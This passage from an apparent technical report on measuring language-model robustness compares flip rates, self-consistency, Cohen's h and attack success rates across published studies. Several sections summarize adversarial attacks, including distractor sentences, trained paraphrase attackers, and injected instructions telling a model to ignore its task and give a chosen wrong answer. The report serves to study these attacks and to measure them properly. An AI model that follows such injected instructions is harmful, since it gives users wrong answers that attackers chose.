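Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, used both kinds of measure to test systems that answer questions about images. They generated over 190,000 pairs of questions. In some pairs, for example, "a van or a truck" became "a truck or a van", and in others the researchers blurred or cropped parts of the image that had no bearing on the question. For n answer-preserving pairs, their three measures are:

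accuracy = correct answers / 2n

self-consistency = pairs with the same answer twice / n

comprehensive accuracy = pairs with two correct answers / n

Comprehensive accuracy is strict accuracy for two versions of a question. Subtracting it from self-consistency gives the share of pairs in which the system gave the same wrong answer twice. LXMERT, the most accurate of the six models overall, had a self-consistency of 89.3% and a comprehensive accuracy of 69.8% on yes-or-no questions with altered phrasing or word order, so it gave the same wrong answer twice in 19.5% of the pairs. On questions that listed two or three choices, its self-consistency was 69.7% and its comprehensive accuracy was 47.3%, so it repeated a wrong answer in 22.4% of the pairs.

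A weak system can be more consistent than a strong one. When the researchers obscured parts of the image, the simplest model in the study kept its original answer 80.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for LXMERT.

Jimenez and colleagues also included pairs in which the correct answer should change, such as "Are there any apples in this picture?" and "Are there no apples in this picture?" The models changed their answers in only 18% to 28% of the negated pairs. A stable answer can therefore be a sign that the system has ignored part of the question, although these pairs don't test robustness in the sense used here.

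The four-cell table gives only a range for self-consistency. In the 1,000-question example, the 730 kept answers are consistent and the 120 lost or repaired ones are not. The other 150 questions were wrong both times, but the table doesn't show whether the two wrong answers were the same, so self-consistency could be from 73% to 88%. If the questions were yes-or-no and the system always answered yes or no, it would be exactly 88%, because each question would have only one possible wrong answer.

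Changes from one wrong answer to another can be common. On GSM8K, the set of arithmetic word problems, Faghih and colleagues calculated how often two randomly chosen paraphrases of a problem would get different answers. For the smallest Qwen 3 model, the answers would differ in 42% of pairs. One answer would be right and the other wrong in 23% of pairs, and both would be wrong in the other 19%.

Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers, since two coin tosses match half the time. Cho and Watson adjust for such chance matches with Fleiss's kappa, a statistic from studies of human raters:

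kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On validation questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a kappa of 0.87 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.43 on BoolQ. Its kappa was 0.30 on MathQA, where it was also much less accurate. Adjusting for chance doesn't make scores fully comparable between question formats, because kappa still depends on the number of answer options and is often higher when there are fewer. A system that repeats the same mistakes also gets a high kappa.

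### Net and total effects

The flip rate treats each altered result as either right or wrong. When each question has several variants, a finer measure can reflect how many the system answered correctly. Averaging per-question PDRs works badly, as described earlier.

*A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* replaces the PDR with Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions. If p_clean and p_altered are a question's scores before and after alteration, the rescaled version is

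effect = (2/π) × (arcsin √p_altered − arcsin √p_clean)

The result runs from −1, when a correct answer becomes wrong in every variant, to +1, when a wrong answer becomes correct in every variant. Reversing a change flips the sign but keeps the size, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives +0.5 and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives −0.5.

Suppose a system correctly answers the clean version of one question and four of its five variants. The effect is −0.295. On another question, it answers the clean version wrongly but one of the five variants correctly, for an effect of +0.295. The average of the two signed effects, which measures net change, is zero. The average of their absolute values, which measures total change, is 0.295. With a single variant per question, these two averages are the −0.02 and 0.12 from the 1,000-question example.

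The arcsine gives extra weight to changes near 0 and 1, which are easier to detect statistically. A correct answer that fails in one of five variants therefore counts as a loss of 0.295 rather than 0.2. This weighting is reasonable for a statistical test, but it makes the result harder to interpret than a share of lost answers.

On PopQA, a set of factual questions that the researchers altered with typos, changes in capitalization and paraphrases, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 37% to 33%. The signed effect, which measures net change, was −0.04, while the unsigned effect, which measures total change, was 0.15. As with lost and repaired answers, half the sum of 0.15 and 0.04 gives the contribution from falls, about 0.095, and half their difference gives the contribution from gains, about 0.055. By the conventional labels for Cohen's h, the net effect is "very small" and the total effect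 is "small", but these labels come from general statistics and aren't based on how many errors a user would tolerate.

Flan-T5-XXL, an older and smaller model, looked much more robust on the same questions, with a signed effect of 0.00 and an unsigned effect of 0.06. But it answered only 13% of the clean questions correctly, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong, and a question that a model gets wrong in every version has an effect of zero. On BoolQ, where both models had a clean accuracy of around 90%, the unsigned effects were much closer, at 0.07 for Llama and 0.05 for Flan-T5-XXL.

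## What determines an attack success rate?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the system under test, the attacker, and the rule for counting successes. People often quote it as if it described only the system.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons between ASRs often have the same flaw as comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. Including more patients would not fix that comparison. The paper's examples concern attempts to make chatbots produce harmful text, but the argument applies equally to wrong answers.

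### Distracting sentences

The best-known early attack on question-answering systems is AddSent, by Jia and Liang. A program changes some words of a SQuAD question so that it asks about something else, invents an answer of the right type, and combines the two into a statement. The question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others remove any sentence that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. This leaves up to five sentences for each question. AddSent tries each one at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the system's worst answer.

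Jia and Liang used AddSent to attack sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions. The average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and the best score under attack was 46.6. When the attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one in the four systems they studied most closely, the wrong answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time.

They also tested AddOneSent, which adds one approved sentence at random without consulting the system. This report calls AddOneSent a corruption and AddSent an attack, although both draw on the same sentences. The sixteen systems averaged 46.6 with AddOneSent. A random sentence therefore accounts for 28.8 points of the 39-point drop under AddSent, and picking the worst sentence accounts for the other 10.2. Chance errors probably account for some of those 10.2 points, since people also did worse when only the worst of several attempts counted.

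Jia and Liang call the score under attack "adversarial accuracy":

adversarial accuracy = (1/N) × Σ (score on the attacker's version of question i)

Like accuracy under corruption, the AddSent score is an average over the whole test set, but it averages the worst case for each question, as HELM's robustness score does. It isn't an attack success rate, because it includes questions that the system got wrong before the attack.

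### Which questions and variants count

An ASR normally covers only questions that the system first answered correctly, but researchers check this in different ways. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that replies with an option, a probability or a score instead of text, on 862 questions with twelve attack methods. A question was eligible if Jev answered the original version correctly in two runs before the attack and in at least two of three runs afterwards. The attack succeeded if at least two of three answers to the altered question were wrong. Repeating the runs keeps most chance errors out of the count.

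A variant also had to pass a review confirming that its correct answer was unchanged. Hu and colleagues dropped the variants that failed this review, and the attacks succeeded on 46.3% of the remaining cases. When they instead counted the rejected variants as failed attacks, the rate was 32.3%. Both figures are legitimate. The first measures how often valid variants succeed, while the second also reflects how often the attacker produces a valid one.

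The second rule can make one attacker look much better than another at confusing a system. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that lead other models to answer wrongly. They tested it on 323 TruthfulQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. With one paraphrase per question, the trained writer produced 147 wrong answers (45.5%), compared with 98 (30.3%) for the same writer before training. But a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning counted as a failed attack, and only 64.7% of paraphrases kept the meaning before training, compared with 87.5% after. If those shares hold for the 323 questions, valid paraphrases succeeded about 47% of the time before training and 52% after, so most of the improvement came from writing more valid paraphrases rather than more confusing ones.

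Eligibility also depends on what counts as the clean version. *LLM Robustness Against Misinformation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bondarenko and Viehweger, 2024) tested four models on medical questions without any context, with correct excerpts from research papers, and with false text written by another model. It defines the ASR over questions answered correctly without context, which were 54% to 65% of the total. With correct excerpts, the models answered 78% to 80% correctly. The ASR therefore leaves out questions that a model could answer only with the excerpts, although false text might well cause wrong answers to those too.

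The published rates also don't fit this definition. False text from the Llama model reduced the accuracy of another model, Gemma, on open-ended questions from 35.4% to 3.6%. Gemma must therefore have lost at least about 90% of its original correct answers, since no more than 3.6 of the original 35.4 percentage points could have remained. The paper reports an ASR of 57.7%, so it must have been calculated another way. Readers can make this check whenever a paper reports accuracy before and after an attack.

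### How many variants the attacker tries

An attacker who tries several variants of each question can count successes by question or by variant. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, a benchmark for models like Jev, define both rates. For eligible question i, let K_i be the number of variants, and let s_ij be 1 if variant j makes the system answer wrongly and 0 if it doesn't. With N eligible questions,

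sample-level ASR = Σ_i max_j s_ij / N

candidate-level ASR = Σ_i Σ_j s_ij / Σ_i K_i

The sample-level rate is the share of questions for which at least one variant succeeds. The candidate-level rate is the share of all variants that succeed.

Suppose an attacker tries 20 variants of each of ten questions, and exactly one variant succeeds on each of eight questions. The sample-level ASR is 8/10, or 80%, but the candidate-level ASR is 8/200, or 4%. If instead all 20 variants of one question succeeded and no others did, both rates would be 10%. The candidate-level rate can be higher when some questions have more variants than others. If nine variants of one question all succeed and the only variant of a second question fails, the candidate-level rate is 90% and the sample-level rate is 50%.

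The label "ASR" can refer to different rates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers tests for harmful output, uses it for the share of individual attempts that succeed, and uses "break rate" for the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The automated attacker deliberately explores many unproductive routes, which lowers the ASR. In several areas its attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios.

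If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. Over 392 attempts, it has a 98% chance of working at least once.

On real questions the rate rises more slowly than this, because some questions are much easier to break than others. Yu and colleagues compared one paraphrase with five on SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. The last column of the table shows the rate the formula would give if every question were equally easy to break:

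| Model tested | Questions answered correctly at first | Wrong after one paraphrase | Wrong after at least one of five | Formula's prediction for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 5,437 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3,413 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 2,288 | 36.8% | 73.7% | 90% |

DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B with one paraphrase but much better with five, because its errors were concentrated on fewer questions. The number of attempts can therefore affect which system looks more robust, although the two models' results aren't directly comparable because their eligible questions differed. Qwen2.5-7B got 147 of the 323 TruthfulQA questions wrong with one paraphrase and 277 with five.

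### Whether feedback guides the search

An attacker can write all the variants in advance, as in the paraphrase test, or search, using the system's answers to decide what to try next. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of searching, using 465 pairs of a question and an attack method. The first variant succeeded on 13.1% of the pairs, attacks succeeded within 24 queries to the system on 29.0%, and the full search succeeded on 43.2%.

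The full search had more attempts, could choose the best of them, and received feedback, so the comparison doesn't show how much feedback alone contributed. The number of attempts clearly isn't the only factor, though. If every pair had the same 13.1% chance of being broken on each independent attempt, 24 attempts would have broken 97% of them. Many pairs evidently resisted almost everything the attacker tried.

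The number of queries needed for a successful attack also varied by method. The median was 24 for methods that added an argument or an instruction and 578 for methods that changed individual characters, so an attacker limited to 100 queries would have missed most of the character changes that eventually succeeded.

Lan and colleagues report a similar range for eight text-editing methods, which they tested on 204 MMLU items that Jev had answered correctly. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 28.4%, counting only variants for which two other models still found the reference answer. The most successful method made an average of 5,756 queries per item across four datasets, while the least successful made about 16. The methods also differ in other ways, so the extra queries may not explain the whole gap.

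A search tends to find weaknesses specific to the system it queries. When Jia and Liang tested BiDAF, its F1 was 45.7 with a random added sentence, 40.3 with the sentence that worked best against a different system, and 34.3 with the one that worked best against BiDAF itself. They also tried AddAny, which searches much longer for a sequence of ten words and ignores grammar. The sequences it found by querying BiDAF reduced BiDAF's F1 from 75.5 to 4.8, while those it found by querying the other system reduced it only to 57.1.

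It is therefore misleading to compare the ASR of a system tested on variants found by searching against it with the ASR of a system tested on variants found for another. Hu and colleagues tested eight other models on the variants they had found for Jev, without searching again, and 34.0% to 51.7% of those models' correct answers became wrong. Open-Jev-9B, one of the eight, had an ASR of 45.5%, close to Jev's 46.3%. But a search against Open-Jev-9B itself would very likely have found more errors, so Hu and colleagues describe the rates for the eight models as lower bounds.

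### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

Some attackers want a particular wrong answer, such as approval of a fraudulent insurance claim. A targeted ASR counts only that answer as a success. For the same questions and variants, it can't be higher than an ASR that counts every wrong answer. The two are equal on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

Comparing how often an attack causes any wrong answer with how often it causes a specific one helps to show what the attack is doing. Lan and colleagues added text to MMLU questions telling each model to choose a specific wrong option. Jev gave a wrong answer to 56.3% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, and every one of those answers was the specified option. Another model, Bosun, gave a wrong answer to 71.9% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, but chose the specified option on only 46.9%. The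 added text apparently determined which wrong answer Jev gave, but it often made Bosun answer incorrectly without steering it to the specified option.

The targeted and overall attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable only if they cover the same questions. In *JevAdvBench*, the targeted ASR is 64.5% and the overall ASR is 46.3%. The targeted rate can be higher because it covers only multiple-choice questions and only the methods that aim at a chosen answer, which include the most successful ones.

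### Pooling several methods

A single ASR often combines several attack methods. Of the twelve methods used against Jev, the weakest, changing the order of the options, succeeded on 2.4% of eligible questions. The strongest, an instruction to ignore the task and give a particular answer, succeeded on 92.0%.

The combined figure of 46.3% is the number of successes divided by the number of eligible question-method pairs, so methods that apply to more questions have more weight. A simple average of the twelve rates would be 43.8%. For 91.5% of the questions that Jev had answered correctly, at least one method succeeded, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can try all twelve.

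The combined rate depends heavily on which methods the researchers include. Adding several weak methods would lower it without making Jev more robust. The any-method rate can't fall when researchers add a method, as long as the set of eligible questions stays the same, but it tends to rise as they add more.

In the same tests, Jev's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.8%, a performance drop rate (PDR) of 42.1%. However, the first accuracy covers all 862 questions, while the second leaves out those that Jev got wrong before the attack. When Hu and colleagues used the same questions for both, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 53.9%, a PDR of 45.7%. That is close to the ASR of 46.3%, as expected when there are hardly any wrong answers that the attack could turn into right ones.

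### Marking errors

Mistakes by the grader change the ASR too. Let T be the share of wrong answers that the grader marks as wrong, and F the share of right answers that it marks as wrong. For a test with one attempt per question, Chouldechova and colleagues show that

expected measured ASR = T × true ASR + F × (1 − true ASR)

A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still make their attack success rates (ASRs) look different when they are the same. Suppose the true ASR is 50% for both systems, and the grader marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. If it marks 76% of the first system's wrong answers and 16% of its right answers as wrong, the measured ASR is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second system, its measured ASR is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the grader separately on each system and each type of attack, which researchers rarely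 do.

### Do attack success rates exaggerate the risk?

An ASR of 50% doesn't mean that half of a system's correct answers would fail in normal use, because ordinary users don't search for wordings that cause errors. When Lan and colleagues gave Jev four ordinary paraphrases of each MMLU item, at least one valid paraphrase produced a wrong answer on 1.0% of the items, about as often as rerunning the unchanged item eight times did. At least one of their attack methods succeeded on 52.0%. In one set of tests by Faghih and colleagues, ordinary paraphrases changed the average accuracy of eight models by between 0.9 and 4.4 points, and one of the eight improved. These are net changes, so more answers may have been lost and repaired than the figures show, but they're still far below the rates that attacks produce.

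However, a low ASR doesn't prove that a system is safe, because a different attack might have succeeded. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on passages with added sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to its new clean score of 75.1. They then changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning. The retrained system scored 39.2, only about five points more than the original system. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

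This also makes a more recent success hard to interpret. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a small language model that came out after AddSent. It scored 85.5% by exact match on ordinary SQuAD questions and 68.9% on AddSent ones. After they trained it on AddSent examples too and added a further step to help it tell similar names apart, it scored 90.7% and 89.9%. This almost closed the gap, but they didn't test the model on a modified attack like Jia and Liang's, so it may have become more robust in general, or it may have learned what AddSent sentences look like.

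A sample-level attack success rate shows that errors can occur, but not how often they do. If the successful variants are valid and the errors aren't due to chance, the rate is a lower bound on the share of eligible questions that a system would get wrong under some permitted alteration. A longer search can raise that bound considerably. AddSent reduced the average F1 of four systems from 75.7 to 31.3. AddAny, which uses many more queries and doesn't require grammatical sentences, reduced it to 6.7.

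## Can accuracy stay the same while many answers change?

An ordinary change to the questions, such as a typo or a paraphrase, can correct about as many answers as it makes wrong, so accuracy barely moves. In the earlier example, where accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, anywhere from 2% to 42% of the answers could have switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### What two accuracies reveal about the flip rate

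The system answered 20 fewer of the 1,000 questions correctly after the alteration, so at least 20 answers must have changed from correct to incorrect.

The upper limit comes from counting errors. A result that changed is wrong in exactly one of the two versions. The system made 200 errors on the clean questions and 220 on the altered ones, so at most 420 results can have changed, and only if it got no question wrong both times. A changed result is also correct in exactly one version, so the number of changes can't exceed the total number of correct answers either. That second ceiling matters only when the two accuracies average less than 50%. Together,

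|A_clean − A_altered| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of (A_clean + A_altered) and (2 − A_clean − A_altered)

The range of possible flip rates is widest for systems of middling accuracy. Two scores of 50% are consistent with any flip rate from 0% to 100%, two scores of 95% with at most 10%, and two scores of 99% with at most 2%. Many answers can therefore change without affecting the score when a model scores 60% on a benchmark, but only a few can when it scores close to 100%.

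Scoring groups of questions separately can narrow the range of how many results may have changed. Suppose a 1,000-question test has 700 easy questions, on which the system goes from 686 correct answers to 665, and 300 hard ones, on which it goes from 114 to 115. At most 49 easy results can have changed, because the two runs had 14 + 35 errors on those questions. At most 229 hard results can have changed, because the two runs had 114 + 115 correct answers. The maximum for the whole test is therefore 278, compared with 420 when it is calculated from the overall scores alone.

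In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate limits this way separately for each class of image. They also describe a change that even the flip rate does not detect. A classifier may label an image correctly both before and after it is altered, but with much less confidence the second time, so a system that rejects uncertain answers would accept the first answer and withhold the second.

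Real flip rates can be far below the maximum. *TIVS* (Qiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLLaVA, a small model that answers questions about images, on yes-or-no questions. The model turns each image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and the test shuffled that sequence. This changes the model's internal data rather than the question, but the counting works the same way. The model answered 50 of 64 questions correctly before the shuffle and 50 after it. Of the 28 results that could have changed, four did. Two correct answers became wrong, and two wrong answers became correct.

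On a separate set of 192 questions, three shuffles lowered accuracy by an average of 0.17 percentage points and changed 4.69% of the answers. Those percentages imply that, over the three shuffles, 14 answers went from right to wrong and 13 went from wrong to right.

### Why losses and repairs cancel out

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* reports that compressed language models usually score within two points of the original model but often give different answers to 5% or more of the questions, and in one case to 13.6%. Accuracy stays nearly the same when about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This near balance is surprising because, on a question with four options, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer that changes at random has only a one-in-three chance of becoming correct.

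Systems also usually give fewer wrong answers than right ones. If a system is 80% accurate, its accuracy stays the same only if its wrong answers become right at four times the rate at which its right answers become wrong. If each question had four options and changed answers landed on the other three at random, wrong answers would have to change twelve times as often as right ones.

Accuracy can probably stay the same because mild alterations mostly affect answers that were only narrowly preferred, which can change in either direction, and because wrong answers are more likely than right ones to be narrowly preferred. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of altered French questions, supports part of this explanation. It groups the questions that six models first answered correctly by the preferred option's lead over the runner-up. In all six models, the quarter of questions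 with the smallest lead had the most correct answers become wrong. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) describes earlier research with a similar finding, that compressing a model lowered its confidence most on questions it was already unsure about.

Zhang and colleagues, who put meaningless text in front of questions, measured uncertainty by how much a model's results varied when it answered the unaltered question repeatedly. Results tended to change more on questions where the model was uncertain, but the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was only 0.21. Sampling noise would have kept it below about 0.43 even if the two were perfectly related, so the relationship is real but leaves much of the change unexplained. Uncertainty didn't predict whether results would get better or worse.

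A model's confidence doesn't reliably show when its accuracy has dropped, either. In the French study, Qwen3-14B's average confidence was about 46% both in one group of answers to the original questions and in the corresponding group for heavily altered questions. Its accuracy was 51% in the first group and 34% in the second.

The word-swapping rule in Tran's tool, another mild alteration, changed around fifty answers in each model with little net effect on accuracy. Some swaps changed the answer even though the question kept the same number of tokens.

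### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to measure both net and total change. They used up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions in many fields; and SimpleQA Verified. They made ten 10,000-token texts out of random strings of letters such as "qzdk" and "cfkywa", and put each text in a separate message before the question. They ran the eight models with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting for models that don't allow this.

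Write s_i0 for the probability of a correct answer to question i without added text, and s_ij for the probability with text j. The researchers estimated both from the repeated runs described earlier. The average change over the M = 10 texts is

Δ_i = (1/M) × Σ_j s_ij − s_i0

The study's two main measures for N questions are

Instability = (1/N) × Σ_i |Δ_i|

Worst-tail Degradation = −(average of Δ_i over the 10% of questions with the lowest Δ_i)

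Suppose the chance of a correct answer falls by 0.5 on one question out of ten, rises by 0.4 on another and stays the same on the rest. Accuracy falls by one point, but Instability is nine points. Worst-tail Degradation is 50 points because the worst tenth is a single question. Chance variation inflates both measures, so the researchers subtracted the amount they would expect if the added text had no effect.

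These are the results for five of the models on GPQA:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

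GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning. Its accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks, and its Instability and Worst-tail Degradation were highest on GPQA, whose figures are in the table.

Mistral Large 3's overall accuracy on GPQA fell by only three points, but it did much worse on some questions. On the worst tenth, 19 of the 190 questions, its chance of a correct answer fell by an average of 53 points. Those drops alone would have lowered overall accuracy by about five points, but improvements on other questions partly offset them.

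Accuracy on most questions hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that fell most accounted for 88% of the total change. For example, GPT-5.4 correctly answered that Liverpool came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, but it answered Napoli when the question followed a piece of nonsense. When asked which vowel has no vertical axis of symmetry, it chose Z, which isn't a vowel, but with nonsense in front of the question it correctly chose E.

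Instability can also miss changes, because it averages over the ten texts before taking the absolute value. If five texts raise the chance of a correct answer by 0.3 and five lower it by 0.3, the question counts as unchanged. The published figures may therefore understate how much a single answer depends on which text comes first. Low clean accuracy can also keep Instability low, as it did for Flan-T5-XXL. GPT-4.1 had an Instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, where its clean accuracy was 3.8%.

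### Which questions change

The questions that change mostly differ from model to model, which suggests that few are fragile for every model. Zhang and colleagues compared the per-question changes of every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA Verified. They also listed the tenth of MMLU-Pro questions on which each model's performance fell most, and compared these lists in pairs. Of the questions on at least one list, an average of 9% were on both, compared with 5% for random lists.

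Noise can't explain this. When the researchers split one model's runs in half and compared the changes in the two halves, the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.73. Each model is consistently sensitive on particular questions, but those questions differ between models, so a list of fragile questions compiled with one model does little to help predict another model's failures. Ambiguous wording doesn't seem to be the main cause of this sensitivity, since answers to questions that three other models flagged as ambiguous were no more likely to change.

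For the same model, the changes caused by one kind of added text only partly predict those caused by another. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 random words, web pages and earlier questions with answers. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between the changes caused by different kinds of text averaged 0.37. As few as ten tokens of nonsense changed some results, but these changes correlated only weakly with those caused by 10,000 tokens (0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for GPT-5.5).

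### Reasoning and further training

Letting a model reason before answering reduces the instability. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to think step by step on MMLU-Pro, its Instability fell from 4.3 to 1.3 and its Worst-tail Degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. The average change in accuracy rounded to 0.0 points both with and without the instruction, so an aggregate test would have shown no benefit. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA Verified, where Worst-tail Degradation fell from 11.8 to 7.6. Step-by-step thinking can correct an arithmetic error more easily than a misremembered fact.

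GPT-5.4 improved sharply when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from none to low. Raising it from medium to high didn't reduce Worst-tail Degradation further. At the highest setting, the model made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule.

Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, had the opposite effect in two pairs of models tested on MMLU. These smaller models read 1,000 tokens of nonsense, and the researchers used the probability each model gave to the correct option instead of repeated answers:

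| Model | Clean accuracy | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 12B, before post-training** | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
| **Gemma 4 12B, after** | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4 | 40.7 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B, before post-training** | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B, after** | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3 | 21.3 |

Gemma became slightly more robust by accuracy alone, but less robust by the other two measures. Its Worst-tail Degradation may have risen partly because its clean accuracy rose by 20 points, which gave it more correct answers to lose. Having more correct answers to lose can't explain much of the increase for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by only 1.3 points.

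### Paraphrased questions

Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrasing, a more ordinary change than putting pages of gibberish before a question. They used 13 models and four benchmarks: SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They included only paraphrases that passed automatic checks for unchanged meaning. A model's average accuracy over all the wordings was usually within five points of its accuracy on the original questions, and the largest difference was 7.3 points.

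The researchers also compared each model's result on the original question with its majority result across the paraphrases. In the most striking case, Qwen 3 1.7B had an accuracy of 16.9% on TruthfulQA by either method, but the two results disagreed on 23.1% of the questions.

On TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, however, this mismatch rate includes the moves between "incorrect" and "not attempted" mentioned earlier, which neither lose nor repair a correct answer. The published percentages imply the following counts:

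| Model and benchmark | Questions | Lost | Repaired | Change in accuracy | Flip rate | Published mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA** | 385 | 22 | 22 | 0.0 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| **GPT-4.1, SimpleQA** | 1,040 | 45 | 46 | +0.1 | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| **GPT-4.1, GSM8K** | 970 | 17 | 13 | −0.4 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| **Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K** | 970 | 28 | 27 | −0.1 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
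| **GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K** | 929 | 52 | 66 | +1.5 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| **Qwen 3 0.6B, GSM8K** | 938 | 94 | 72 | −2.3 | 17.7% | 17.7% |

About half of the disagreement for Qwen 3 1.7B came from questions that moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Qwen 3 0.6B shows this more clearly on SimpleQA. Its accuracy was 0.0% both times, so it had no correct answers to lose, yet its mismatch rate was 9.1%. Whether a model gives a false answer or declines to answer matters to users, but it is separate from whether the model keeps its correct answers.

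GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so the mismatch rate is the same as the flip rate. For GPT-4.1 it was about 3%, which is much less alarming than 23%. Gains and losses still cancel out under this stricter count, though. Qwen 3 4B lost 28 correct answers and corrected 27 wrong ones, so its accuracy changed by one question out of 970. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 52 correct answers but corrected more than that, so its accuracy rose. In weaker models, the changes hidden by overall accuracy can still affect more than a tenth of the questions.

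The GSM8K results also fit the close-call explanation. GPT-4.1 lost 1.9% of its correct answers and corrected 22.4% of its wrong ones. GSM8K answers are numbers the model has to work out, so it could hardly have corrected so many by switching to another number at random. It must already have been able to solve many of those problems but made mistakes on the original wording.

Strict and best-case accuracy show more variation than the vote does. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording and averaged 37.4% over all the wordings. But it answered 25.0% correctly in every wording (strict) and 49.2% correctly in at least one (best-case). Whether it answered correctly depended on the wording for 24% of the questions, almost three times the flip rate in the table.

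Qwen 3 4B had the largest gap on TruthfulQA, with a strict accuracy of 16.9% and a best-case accuracy of 63.0%. Its average accuracy was less than three points higher than its accuracy on the original questions. The gaps between strict and best-case accuracy would be smaller with fewer paraphrases, so they aren't directly comparable with a flip rate based on two results.

Turning on reasoning mode also lowered the flip rate on GSM8K, from 17.7% to 12.5% for Qwen 3 0.6B and from 4.8% to 2.8% for Qwen 3 8B.

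### When accuracy does move

Losses and repairs stop cancelling out when an alteration is severe enough. Qiao and colleagues also rounded the numbers in TinyLLaVA's image vectors to a limited set of values. The fewer the values, the more detail the model lost. The model had answered 152 of the 192 questions correctly with the original vectors, and the published rates imply these results after rounding:

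| Number of possible values | Lost | Repaired | Accuracy after rounding | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **256** | 4 | 3 | 78.6% | 3.6% |
| **64** | 45 | 19 | 65.6% | 33.3% |
| **16** | 77 | 19 | 49.0% | 50.0% |

The mildest rounding changed seven answers and reduced the number of correct answers by one. The most severe lowered accuracy by 30 points, to about chance level. Choosing each answer by coin toss would make about 76 of the 152 correct answers wrong and about 20 of the 40 wrong answers right, which is almost exactly what happened.

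Mild alterations mainly change answers the model was nearly undecided about, while severe ones also change answers it would otherwise have given confidently, most of which are correct. Average accuracy therefore detects severe alterations much better than mild ones.

Some mild alterations also have a clear net effect. In the tests with meaningless text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points of accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, with an Instability of 6.9. Most of the changes were therefore for the worse, so the drop in accuracy captured most of the effect.

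Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA instead rose from 57.2% to 65.7%, although the added text contained nothing about science. Its Instability was 13.6 points, so the rise of 8.5 points consists of roughly 11 points of gains and 2.5 points of losses. Most of the losses came from the 19 worst-affected questions, where the model's chance of a correct answer dropped by an average of 21.5 points.

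## How many of the changed answers are due to chance?

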